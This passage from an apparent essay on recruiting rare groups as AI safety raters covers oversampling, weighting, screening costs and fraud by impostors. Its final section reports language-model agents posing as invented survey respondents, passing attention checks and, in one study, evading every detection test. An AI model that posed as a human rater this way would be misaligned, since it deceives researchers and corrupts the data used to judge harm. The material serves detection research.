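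On DICES-350, the index was 1.14 for Latine raters, 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. Only the result for White men remained significant after correction for the number of groups tested, and it comes from just nine people. These men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Rastogi and colleagues used the same index on DIVE, where Black raters scored 1.12 and the youngest Black raters nearly 1.4.

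Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, a much larger dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa each had an index clearly above 1. Raters from China and culturally related countries had an index of almost exactly 1 overall, but those over 50 had an index of 2.2. A group can therefore seem to have no shared perspective because the researcher has defined it too broadly.

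### Studies that find little

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand papers for safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics and countries. They found eight, including DIVE, D3 and part of DICES. For each dataset, they fitted a model with no information about groups, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Adding these demographics reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of only 5.25% (range 0.8% to 10.5%). Adding raters' cultural zones instead reduced it by a similar average of 5.08%.

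*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found even less difference between groups. In the study, 550 people chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who spreads lies. The researchers had written each pair so that one action expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. The share was 42% in both the United States and England, and ranged from 41% to 47% across age groups.

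Demographics don't predict an individual's ratings very well either. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's own past behavior or moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographics did. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), some studies that reported gains from demographic information had not compared it with giving the model each rater's ID. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell whether a model has learned about groups or only learned to recognize individuals. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of harm ratings, found that demographic and psychological traits mattered mainly in combination, so any single trait is a weak predictor.

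But a group can be seriously harmed even when membership is a poor predictor of each member's ratings. In the running case, 60% of members don't object, so the best guess for any one member is "no objection". Knowing who belongs to the group therefore wouldn't improve a program that predicts each rater's most likely answer.

### How a large gap disappears in an average

Suppose members and other raters judge 98% of items alike, and on the remaining 2% members are 35 points more likely to object. Averaged over all items, the gap is

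$$0.02 \times 35 = 0.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A researcher who compares overall averages would probably conclude that the group is no different. The same thing happens in the regression behind the 5% figure. Saakyan and colleagues modeled the rating $H_{ij}$ that rater $i$ gives item $j$ as, in simplified form,

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta G_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $G_i$ marks membership of a group, $u_i$ is the rater's general strictness, $v_j$ is the item's general harmfulness, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The group's effect $\beta$ is the same for every item. If members react strongly to a few items only, most of that reaction ends up in $\epsilon_{ij}$, as if it were noise. To estimate it, a researcher would add a term that lets the group's effect vary by item. Homan and colleagues describe such a term for race and conversation, but none of the models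 they report includes it.

A group's size also limits how much variation it can explain. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the raters and its average differs from everyone else's by $d$, it contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance between raters. Suppose raters' overall rates of objection have a standard deviation of 15 points, a variance of 225. A group making up 0.5% of raters that was 35 points stricter on every item would contribute about 6, or less than 3% of the total. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor test of whether a rare group needs its own sample.

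Analyzing the same eight datasets item by item gives a different result. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. They then looked for items that most raters in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. One comment in D3, for example, scolded the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Such items made up 11% to 14% of each of the four datasets with enough data for a reasonable estimate, and 3% of a smaller one.

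These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. The procedure accepts a quadrant with only three raters, and if two of them say "unsafe", the estimated probability that most people in the quadrant would agree is 69%. That is enough to flag an item under the main threshold of 50%, provided the other quadrants clearly pass it. When the team raised the threshold to 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%, so many of the original items probably depended on a handful of votes. The method can also miss real harm because it requires a majority. In the running case, 40% of the group object, so the response would not count even with perfect data.

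The study of 550 raters also averages away differences between groups, but in a different way. The empathetic action was the sensible choice in some of its scenarios, and the detached action was in others. Two groups could therefore disagree about many individual scenarios and still choose the empathetic action equally often overall. The scenarios also concerned ordinary advice, so the results provide little evidence about whether people perceive harm differently.

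### Which studies could have detected a concentrated harm

A study can detect a concentrated harm only if it includes relevant items and enough group members judge each one. The table below applies the running case's rates to four studies, assuming that the researcher accepts a finding only if chance would produce it in about one in a thousand items or fewer. The last column gives the probability of detecting the group's higher rate on one relevant item.

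| Data | Items | Raters per item | Group members per item | Objections needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, Black raters | 350 | 104 | 23 | 6 | 95% |
| DIVE, one ethnic group | 1,000 | About 32 | About 6 | 4 | 18% |
| D3, one world region | 4,554 | About 24 | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues, raters from outside the US and England | 2,262 | 10 | Fewer than 1 | – | Practically none |

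DICES-350 does well because every rater judged every conversation, but the 95% applies only when other raters almost never object, and many of its conversations were more contentious than that. If the true rates were the 36% and 70% of the lynching example, a standard test on that conversation alone would detect the difference about 70% of the time. Correcting for tests on all 350 conversations would lower that chance to about 9%. Researchers who search for affected items without knowing in advance which to test will therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

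DICES and DIVE contain far more relevant items than ordinary data, since their conversations and images come from attempts to provoke unsafe output. The small average group differences in these datasets still do not rule out large ones, because the items relevant to a particular group may be few and most of the groups studied are not rare. Each ethnicity made up a fifth of DIVE's pool. DIVE also included only men and women, because Prolific could not supply enough people of other genders for every combination of age and ethnicity.

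The closest example of a rare group in this evidence is the 41 D3 raters (about 1%) who gave their gender as neither man nor woman. Their association index was 2.17, one of the highest in the dataset, although the GRASP paper's text and table differ on whether the result survives correction for multiple tests. The index is also based on little data, because each comment had only about 24 raters and two of the 41 rarely judged the same comment. Taubenfeld and colleagues had even fewer such raters. For three of the four traits, they list 80 ratings from people of other genders, roughly what two people would produce at the study's average of 42 each.

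Saakyan and colleagues trained language models to help developers find D3 comments on which the quadrants disagreed, and the better model identified them moderately well. Predicting each quadrant's judgments was harder, and on D3 the models did not reliably beat a rule that labeled everything unsafe. A model might therefore help choose which comments to show members of a group, but the members would still have to judge them.

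### Whether the disagreement is noise

Some disagreement comes from raters scoring inconsistently rather than from differences of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar content more than once. One rater in PRISM had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person, rating prompts for harm, gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. When one person had rated a pair of similar items, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in the PluriHarms data.

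Removing the most inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A gap between two small groups might therefore also come from inconsistent raters rather than from a real difference in how the groups judge harm.

Random answers usually make real gaps smaller, though. If a fifth of all raters answered by coin toss in the running case, the observed rate of objection would be 42% among members and 14% among others, so the gap would shrink from 35 points to 28. Noise can still produce a false gap when a group has few raters, which the shuffling test in GRASP guards against. In a large sample, noise would create a gap only if one group answered more carelessly than the other, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

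Raters who were more consistent than the median scored harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than less consistent raters. Careless ratings may therefore understate harm more often than they overstate it. Some of the 13-point difference could be an artifact, because someone who gives nearly everything a high score has little room to be inconsistent. Part of the 18.6% may likewise come from closely divided prompts, where removing almost any set of raters could change the majority.

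Filtering raters for consistency could also wrongly exclude members of rare groups. Ghafouri and colleagues used an automatic comparison to identify similar prompts, but four of the seven PluriHarms pairs differed in a way that should have changed the rating. A detail that seems trivial to most people may be what harms a group's members. If members rate two otherwise similar prompts very differently because of that detail, an automatic check could classify those members as unreliable. Showing them the identical item twice, some time apart, would be a fairer test.

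### Disagreement inside the group

Members of a group often disagree with each other too. Thirty percent of the Black raters did not call the lynching exchange unsafe. On DICES-350, agreement among Asian women was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Latine women, the group with the highest agreement, reached 0.24. This disagreement does not necessarily mean that such groups have no view for a developer to sample.

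The running case shows why that doesn't follow. Two randomly chosen members disagree about the response 48% of the time, because 40% object and 60% do not. A member and a non-member disagree 41% of the time. Members therefore disagree with each other more often than with non-members, yet they are eight times as likely as non-members to find the response harmful. GRASP's index corrects for chance and pools many items, so it would not necessarily fall below 1 here. But it measures how united a group is, and a harm can be common in a group whose members disagree about it.

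A developer can sample the rate at which members of the group object and the reasons they give. One recruit is not enough to estimate that rate or to cover the full range of reasons.

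## Oversampling: recruiting more of a group than its share of the population

An estimate for a rare group needs dozens of its members, and recruiting in proportion to the population rarely supplies more than a few. Oversampling means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population, then correcting for the imbalance. Pollsters such as Pew Research Center (2023) routinely recruit extra people from small demographic groups to describe their opinions more precisely, then weight their answers to match each group's share of the population.

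### Strata, targets and weights

The researcher first divides the population into strata, which are groups that don't overlap and together include everyone. The running case has two: the group that makes up 0.5% of users, and all other users. Each stratum gets a target number of raters, depending on how precise an estimate the researcher wants. Recruiters then screen people, which means asking a question or two to establish which stratum a person belongs to, and admit them until both targets are full. Once the raters have judged the responses, the researcher gives everyone in stratum $h$ the weight

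$$w_h = \frac{\text{stratum's share of the population}}{\text{stratum's share of the sample}}.$$

Elliott's *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* defines the weight as the inverse of a person's chance of selection. If everyone in a stratum has the same chance, the two definitions differ only by a constant factor.

If a group makes up 0.5% of users and a developer recruits 400 of its members in a sample of 2,000 raters, the group is 20% of the sample. Each member then gets a weight of 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, and each of the other 1,600 raters gets 0.995/0.80, or about 1.24. In any average over all users, the 400 members count for as much as about eight of the other raters.

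Unequal weights make an average less precise, because some raters' answers count for more than others'. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a quick formula for the loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the weights}}{\text{mean of the weights}}\right)^2.$$

The ratio in brackets is the coefficient of variation. In this sample the weights average 1 and have a variance of 0.24, so the design effect is about 1.24. The 2,000 raters therefore estimate an average over all users about as precisely as 1,616 randomly chosen raters would. Kish's formula is an approximation that ignores how answers differ between strata. An exact calculation with the running case's rates gives a design effect of 1.20.

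This loss doesn't affect the group's own estimate, which uses only the 400 members. They all have the same weight, so an observed 40% has a margin of about 5 points either way. The next table varies the number of members while keeping the total at 2,000 raters. Its last column assumes that the developer finds members by screening users at random.

| Members among 2,000 raters | Design effect for the all-user average | Effective sample size for that average | Margin around the group's 40% | Users to screen |
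|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (proportional) | 1.00 | 2,000 | ±30 points | 2,000 |
| 96 | 1.04 | 1,922 | ±10 points | 19,200 |
| 400 | 1.24 | 1,616 | ±5 points | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1,010 | ±3 points | 200,000 |

Elliott describes oversampling as trading overall precision for precision about a subgroup. For a group this rare, the loss of overall precision is small at first. Going from 10 members to 96 reduces the effective sample size for the overall average by about 4%. The last column shows the main drawback.

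Members of an oversampled group often have unequal weights too, because the researcher also corrects for age, education or region within the group. A survey report by the research organization NORC (2023) lists design effects of 1.64 for its 539 African American respondents, 1.79 for its 593 Hispanic respondents and 2.50 for its 565 Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents. The last group therefore gave only as much precision as 226 randomly chosen people would. At the same design effect, the 400 members in the running case would be equivalent to 160, and the margin of error would grow from 5 points to nearly 8. Kalsbeek, Boyle and colleagues (2007) compared head counts with effective sample sizes in two telephone surveys and advised caution because a design may raise the head count much more than the effective sample size.

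### How weighting hides the harm again

In the sample of 2,000, about 160 members and 80 other raters would object to the response. Without weights, that is 12% of raters, which describes neither the group nor the users as a whole. With weights, it becomes

$$\frac{400 \times 0.025 \times 0.40 + 1{,}600 \times 1.24375 \times 0.05}{2{,}000} = 0.05175,$$

the same 5.2% as before, against 5% without the group. The difference is a sixth of the overall average's margin of error, so nobody looking at that average could tell that the developer had recruited 400 members.

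The 5.2% figure is correct for all users, but the developer has to report the group's rate separately to learn anything about the group. For a chatbot with 900 million users, the group's rate would mean that about 1.8 million of its members find this kind of response harmful. The same problem arises in training if a developer weights the group's preferences back to 0.5%.

The separate figure also helps when nobody knows the group's size. If the developer assumes the group is 0.5% of users but its true share is 1%, the weighted average comes out at 5.2% instead of 5.35%, but the estimate of 40% within the group doesn't change.

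### What it costs to find members

If a group makes up a share $p$ of the people a recruiter contacts, finding one member takes about $1/p$ contacts on average, or 200 if the share is 0.5%. Kalton's *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) describes oversampling as fairly straightforward when the sampling frame shows who belongs to the group, and a major challenge when it does not.

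A Swedish health survey illustrates the $1/p$ rule for a group whose share is almost exactly that of the running case. In 2018 Sweden's Public Health Agency invited a random sample of 282,086 people, and 117,178 responded. *Transgender-based disparities in suicidality*, which analyzed the answers, counted 533 people (0.5%) who said that they were or had been transgender. That is one for every 220 respondents, but one for every 529 invitations, because most of the people invited did not respond.

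TransPop, a comparable study in the United States, surveyed a national probability sample of transgender adults. Reisner, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual orientation in transgender adults in the United States*, describe how it recruited through the polling company Gallup between April 2016 and December 2018, first by dialing random telephone numbers and later also by sampling addresses. Interviewers asked people about their sex at birth and current gender. Adults whose answers identified them as transgender received a longer questionnaire online or by mail if they had more than a basic education and could answer in English. TransPop ended with 274 transgender participants and a comparison group of 1,162 others, which took much less time to recruit.

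Generations, a companion study of lesbian, gay and bisexual adults who are not transgender, used the same Gallup interviews as TransPop. Meyer, Marken and colleagues (2020) report in *An Innovative Approach to the Design of a National Probability Sample* that Gallup screened 366,644 people through these interviews in the first year. That is more than 1,300 people for each of TransPop's 274 participants, and the true ratio was presumably higher because TransPop kept recruiting for another 21 months. The original plan was to screen about 350,000 adults in one year to find 300 to 500 participants, according to UCLA Health's *Williams Institute at UCLA launches first-of-its-kind study of US transgender population*.

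Generations kept a full account of where people drop out:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Screened by telephone | 366,644 |
| Identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender | 12,837 |
| Met the study's other criteria, such as age | 3,525 |
| Agreed to take part | 2,840 |
| In the final sample | 1,331 |

People who answered yes to the screening question made up 3.5% of those screened, so the $1/p$ rule predicts 29 contacts per recruit, but the study needed 275. Some of the gap was deliberate, because the researchers wanted only three age bands, but more than half of those who agreed to take part never finished the questionnaire. The telephone interview had a response rate of 9.5%, so Gallup had to try to interview far more people than it screened.

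The screening question can also miss members of the group. Gallup normally asked whether a person identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender. Meyer, in *How Do You Measure the LGBT Population in the U.S.?*, compared this with separate questions about sex at birth and current gender, which put transgender adults at 0.49% of the population. The single question missed the 66% of them who identified as straight. For example, a woman recorded as male at birth who is attracted to men might truthfully answer no.

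A cheap first question should therefore be broad, and a more expensive check can then remove anyone it wrongly includes. At the National Academies workshop, the statistician Marc Elliott described a study of a rare bladder disorder that added one question about symptoms to a large national telephone survey. Those who said yes received a longer questionnaire, and those who still seemed to qualify sent in a urine sample. Kalton and Anderson cite a rule that such a design is worthwhile only if the second check costs at least six times as much as the first, and preferably forty times or more. By the same rule, the first question should miss less than about a quarter of the group, whereas Gallup's single question missed two-thirds.

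Once a panel has asked its members whether they belong to a group, its operator can invite those who do directly. The *KFF/The Washington Post Trans Survey* reached 515 transgender adults in about three weeks in 2022 by drawing on three existing probability panels. It may have needed all three, since Gallup's large panel supplied only 252 of the 515.

Screening in opt-in panels is quicker still. For *The Utility of an Online Convenience Panel*, researchers sent invitations to 31,588 people's devices, and 20,493 (65%) answered the questions about gender. If those who answered matched the population's composition, they would include about 100 members of a 0.5% group. *Efficient Screening Methods for the Sampling of Special Populations* (1981) warned that screening could account for most of the cost of collecting data on a rare group, but it was discussing telephone calls and doorstep visits.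 If an online screening answer cost 10 cents, finding 400 members would cost $8,000. Fifty comparisons from each of them, at the low-end price of a dollar, would cost $20,000. An AI developer may therefore be limited less by the price of screening than by the size of the available panel and the risk that people falsely claim membership to get paid work.

### Recruiting where members are concentrated

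A developer might save effort by screening more heavily where members are common, such as among the users of a particular forum. Kalton and Anderson worked out how much this helps. Suppose a concentrated stratum contains a share $W$ of the population and a share $A$ of the rare group. If contacting anyone costs the same, the best design screens the concentrated stratum more heavily than the rest by a factor of

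$$k = \sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_2}},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the group's shares of the two strata. The variance of the group's estimate, relative to screening everyone at the same rate, then comes to

$$R = \left(\sqrt{AW} + \sqrt{(1-A)(1-W)}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to the running case, with a concentrated stratum containing 5% of all users. The last column shows how many people a developer must screen to match the precision of 96 randomly chosen members.

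| Share of the group in the concentrated stratum | Relative variance | People to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 16,900 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 13,800 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 5,200 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 960 |

Oversampling a forum that attracts 5% of users and half the group saves only 28% of the screening, even though group members are ten times as common there as among users in general. The other half of the group is thinly spread over the remaining 95% of users, and the developer still has to find some of them. Kalton and Anderson conclude that the gains are large only if the oversampled stratum both has a high concentration of group members and contains most of the group.

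The gain shrinks further when a member costs more than a non-member, for example when members do a long rating task and everyone else leaves after one question. If a member's ratings cost 100 times as much as a screening answer, the saving in the forum example falls from 28% to about 10% under Kalton and Anderson's formula.

A survey of Cambodian refugees in Long Beach, California, met both conditions unusually well. About 12% of households in the area included an eligible person, meaning someone who had lived in Cambodia under Pol Pot. As Elliott told the National Academies workshop, a local expert walked the whole area and classified each household as likely or unlikely to be Cambodian from clues such as shoes outside the door, Buddhist altars and Southeast Asian plants. The researchers then sampled all of the likely households and a quarter of the unlikely ones. Among the sampled households,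 58% of the likely ones included an eligible person, compared with 2% of the unlikely ones.

These figures imply that the expert's list covered about 86% of eligible households. The researchers had to contact between three and four households for each eligible one, compared with more than eight under ordinary screening. Eligible people from the unlikely households carried four times the weight of the rest, which by Kish's formula gives a design effect of about 1.27. After accounting for this, the design needed a little over half as many contacts as ordinary screening for the same precision.

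Developers are more likely to have a partial list, such as the membership of a patient organization. They can combine it with general screening, provided that they know which recruits from the general screening are also on the list. A person who could enter through either route has a selection chance of

$$\pi = \pi_{\text{list}} + \pi_{\text{screen}} - \pi_{\text{list}}\,\pi_{\text{screen}}$$

if the two draws are independent. Say the developer invites one in ten people on the list and one in a hundred users in general. A listed member then has a chance of 10.9% and a weight of about 9, while an unlisted member has a chance of 1% and a weight of 100. Weights this unequal can cancel much of the saving. Elliott advised that the list should cover at least a third of the group, and that about as many recruits should come from the expensive route as from the cheap one.

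Some designs use each contact to look for several members of a group. In network sampling, also called multiplicity sampling, a person also answers for a defined set of relatives, such as all adult siblings. Someone with siblings in three other households can enter the sample through four households, so researchers reduce that person's weight to compensate. But one sibling can't judge a chatbot's answers for another, so the contacted person would have to give researchers the sibling's name. Kalton and Anderson see a serious ethical problem when this reveals something private, such as an illness. The problem would be worse for a hidden population, whose members may not have told their families that they belong to it.

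### Rater pools formed by group

Researchers have used oversampling in AI rating mainly for groups much larger than 0.5% of the population. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "specialized rater pools" for pools formed by raters' self-described identity instead of at random. They recruited three pools in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. Each pool judged the toxicity of the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to their judgments of identity-related comments. The team also trained a separate model on each pool's ratings so that averaging would not hide the differences between pools.

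That design provides most of what the running case needs: enough members of the group, material relevant to them, and separate results. It worked because African American and LGBTQ people are numerous enough for a recruiter to find without screening tens of thousands of people. The DIVE image dataset likewise oversampled the smaller ethnic groups. Both projects could recruit by characteristics that many people share and that rating platforms commonly record. A developer interested in people recovering from anorexia would probably have to pay for screening on that scale.

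### Members who join and members who do not

Oversampling adds members of a group to a sample but doesn't ensure that they are typical of the group. The weight of 0.025 applies equally to every member, so it can't correct an imbalance among them. Suppose half of the group uses a support forum, and 50% of forum users object to the response, compared with 30% of the rest. A developer who recruits all 400 members from the forum will find a rate of about 50%, with a margin of 5 points. The true rate is 40%, well outside that range. Recruiting more forum users would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 50%.

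Meyer and colleagues describe this bias in community samples of sexual minorities. Recruiters are more likely to reach people who have more contact with the community, and these people may also be more sociable or more politically engaged. Random dialing avoids this problem, but people still choose whether to finish the survey. In Generations, 43% of eligible White people completed the survey, compared with 30% of eligible Black and Latino people. Those who completed it were also older, better educated and richer than those who agreed to take part but did not complete it. Established probability panels lose people too. In the Pew survey, 92% of sampled panel members responded, but the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had left it.

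Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they know the makeup of the whole group. The US census doesn't collect data on sexual orientation, so Generations adjusted its sample to match Gallup's own earlier data on LGBT people. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check how well the adjusted sample represents the LGBT population. Any developer who oversamples a hidden population has the same problem.

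Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. nonprobability sampling*, attributes the recent shift toward volunteer samples partly to the growing cost and imperfections of probability samples and partly to better methods for adjusting volunteer samples to match outside figures. Those methods need reliable outside figures, which do not exist for many hidden groups.

### When cells become too small

A group is rarely uniform, so a developer may want to oversample by age, gender and ethnicity within it. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities make 30 cells. If 400 members were spread evenly, each cell would have about 13 people and a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. To have 96 members in every cell, the developer would need 2,880 members and at least 576,000 screening contacts, and more if some cells are rarer than others.

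TransPop's 274 participants quickly divide into small groups. They included 120 transgender women, 78 transgender men and 76 nonbinary people. Reisner and colleagues could not divide the nonbinary participants by sex at birth because the subgroups would have been too small. Stanton, Trichtinger and colleagues (2025) used the same sample in *Identifying Intersecting Factors Associated With Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* to look for combinations of traits that raise the risk of suicide. They placed Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and Native American participants in one category called "other", which does not describe any actual community.

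Generations included only people who were at least partly Black, Latino or White, because its planners did not expect to find enough Asian or Native American respondents. Native Americans and Alaska Natives make up 1.3% of the US population. If 3.5% of them answered yes to Gallup's question, the same share as in the whole country, a year of screening would have found about 170 people, before age limits and dropouts reduced the number.

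Errors also accumulate when several questions define a cell. If members answer each of three screening questions correctly 95% of the time, only 86% of them are assigned to the right cell.

### Asking the same people repeatedly

After an expensive search for members of a rare group, a developer will want to use the same people again. Suppose it tests a new model version every month on 500 responses relevant to the group, and wants ten members to judge each response. That makes 60,000 judgments a year, or 625 for each of 96 members, most of them about material that may be aimed at people like themselves. Raters outside the group could divide the same amount of work among thousands of people.

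There is little direct evidence on how oversampling affects raters. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 people on Prolific to judge the fairness of short texts and to write down which parts of their own identity or background had influenced the judgment. Participants gave fuller reasons, thought more slowly and sometimes changed their minds. But the exercise was also emotionally demanding, partly because writing about themselves for a stranger left them exposed. They were paid £9 an hour, and the task took 32 minutes on average. Making hundreds of judgments about hostile material may well be harder on people than one such session, but this study did not test that.

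Reusing the same pool also affects the estimates. If the 96 members happen to be 8 points stricter than the group as a whole, every monthly test will contain the same error, and a year of ratings won't reveal it. Month-to-month comparisons are less affected, because a constant error cancels out. A fixed pool is therefore less reliable for estimating how many members a new model harms than for detecting whether the model is worse for the group.

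The developer also has to keep a record of who the members are, which can put them at risk. In TransPop, Gallup stored names separately from answers and did not give the researchers access to the names. The study's ethics board waived signed consent forms because they would have threatened participants' confidentiality.

Limiting each member's work would reduce the strain and the dependence on a few people, but would require a larger pool. With a cap of 100 judgments a year, the monthly tests would need 600 members, and random screening would have to reach about 120,000 people to find them.

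## Establishing who belongs to the group

Screening 120,000 people to find 600 members works only if those who say they belong to the group really do. A screening question is usually a box on a form, and some non-members tick it by mistake or to get paid work. Such errors barely matter in a study of a large group, but when the group makes up 0.5% of users, false members can outnumber real ones.

### False claims and the size of the group

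Suppose the group makes up a share $p$ of the people screened. A fraction $s$ of its members say that they belong, and so does a fraction $f$ of everyone else. The share of real members among all who claim membership is

$$q = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

In the running case, let every real member say so ($s = 1$) and let 1% of non-members claim to belong. Out of 100,000 users, 500 real members and 995 impostors tick the box, so only a third of the claimants are real. If the impostors judge responses as other non-members do, the claimants' rate of objection is

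$$0.334 \times 0.40 + 0.666 \times 0.05 = 0.167.$$

A true rate of 40% therefore appears as about 17%. In the table, 1% of non-members always falsely claim to belong to the group, and only the size of the group varies.

| Group's share of people screened | Real members among claimants | Measured rate of objection (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 39% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 23% |
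| 0.5% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 8% |

Recruiting more claimants makes the figure more precise, but it remains wrong. Detecting a harm is less affected because it takes only one real member who objects, but a developer would need 21 claimants instead of six for a 95% chance of including such a member.

Impostors may also answer differently from other non-members. If they answered by coin toss, the measured rate in the running case would be 47%, which is close to the true rate only by coincidence. But if a group's members objected at 5%, no more than anyone else, the same impostors would raise the group's measured rate to 35%. False claims of membership can therefore make a harm look concentrated in a group when it isn't, as well as hide a real one.

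### Impostors and careless respondents

Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of people misstated characteristics such as demographics or product ownership to qualify. Some saw the criterion in the study itself, while others inferred it after being turned away or from experience with similar studies. As in the table, most screening answers can be honest while most participants are impostors, a pattern the paper describes in its subtitle.

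Wessling, Huber and Netzer collected similar cases from the same platform. In one, 17% of the respondents in a cancer study had also taken part in a shoulder study. In another, a researcher asked for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, and almost 900 started the study. When the researcher asked for a screenshot as proof, all but 33 dropped out. Some of those who left may have been genuine reviewers who didn't want to reveal their accounts, so the number who lied is unknown.

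In a paid survey about flu vaccination, between 10% and 23% of participants misled the researchers about their eligibility, according to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*. If 10% of non-members in the running case claimed to belong to the group, only about one claimant in 21 would actually belong to it. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a false claim about a flu shot is easy to make and hard to disprove.

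Impostors can fill a study of a rare condition within days. One researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, about a survey of parents of children with Prader-Willi syndrome, a rare genetic condition. The survey had room for 150 to 200 people and had attracted about 20. Then, around the third day, it suddenly filled up. The data management team suggested that a well-connected parent had shared the link, but the researcher didn't believe it and closed the survey. Some of this fraud is organized. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts that offer Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale.

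Other respondents click through as fast as they can, without targeting a particular group. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Pew Research Center reported that these respondents made up about 4% to 7% of the opt-in sources and tended to choose positive answers. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, a trait that 0.5% of people have will appear to occur in about 5.5%.

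Bogus respondents cause the largest errors in the groups they claim to belong to. In a 2023 test against reliable outside figures, Pew Research Center found that errors for young and Hispanic adults were nearly twice as large on average as those for the whole population. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups. In an opt-in poll in December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* recounts that the figure was 3% when Pew asked the question in a panel recruited by mail. If bogus answers explain the whole difference, at least 18% of the "young adults" in the opt-in poll were bogus. If developers paid extra to recruit a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, people would have a similar reason to lie about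 belonging to it, and there would be far fewer real members to dilute the false answers.

### Answers written by AI

Software can also claim membership. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an invented person with a set age, race and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention-check trials. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, invented people over 65 reported having children but spending no time at children's sports matches. Questions about life in the group would probably not stop such a program, because it can make up a consistent history.

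Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer surveys on real platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that few people and many agents failed. Every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one of these five, as did 2.4% of the people. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those respondents may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

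Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded and that used the company's own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripted bots rather than AI chatbots. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific has not released it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, counter that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that monitors behavior over time. That distinction is sound, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

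Even the low estimates are a problem for a rare group. If AI agents made up 3% of a pool and a third of them claimed membership to get work, they alone would produce the 1% rate of false claims in the running example.

Cost currently offers some protection against AI agents posing as people. Zhang and colleagues gave an expert full knowledge of their tests and had them design an agent, and the final version was never caught. But the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run per survey, while participants earned $1. Rating work can pay much more. At $28 an hour, the lowest rate in the Community Alignment project, 22.5 minutes would earn $10.50. An agent that loses money on surveys could therefore make money as a rater, if it could pass the vendor's identity checks and do the work.

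A real member of the group can also have a chatbot write their answers, which checking identity documents won't reveal. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a privacy survey with 250 people in mid-2025 and recorded their keystrokes and pasting. The share who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though the researchers had no independent record of who had used it. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected none of using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

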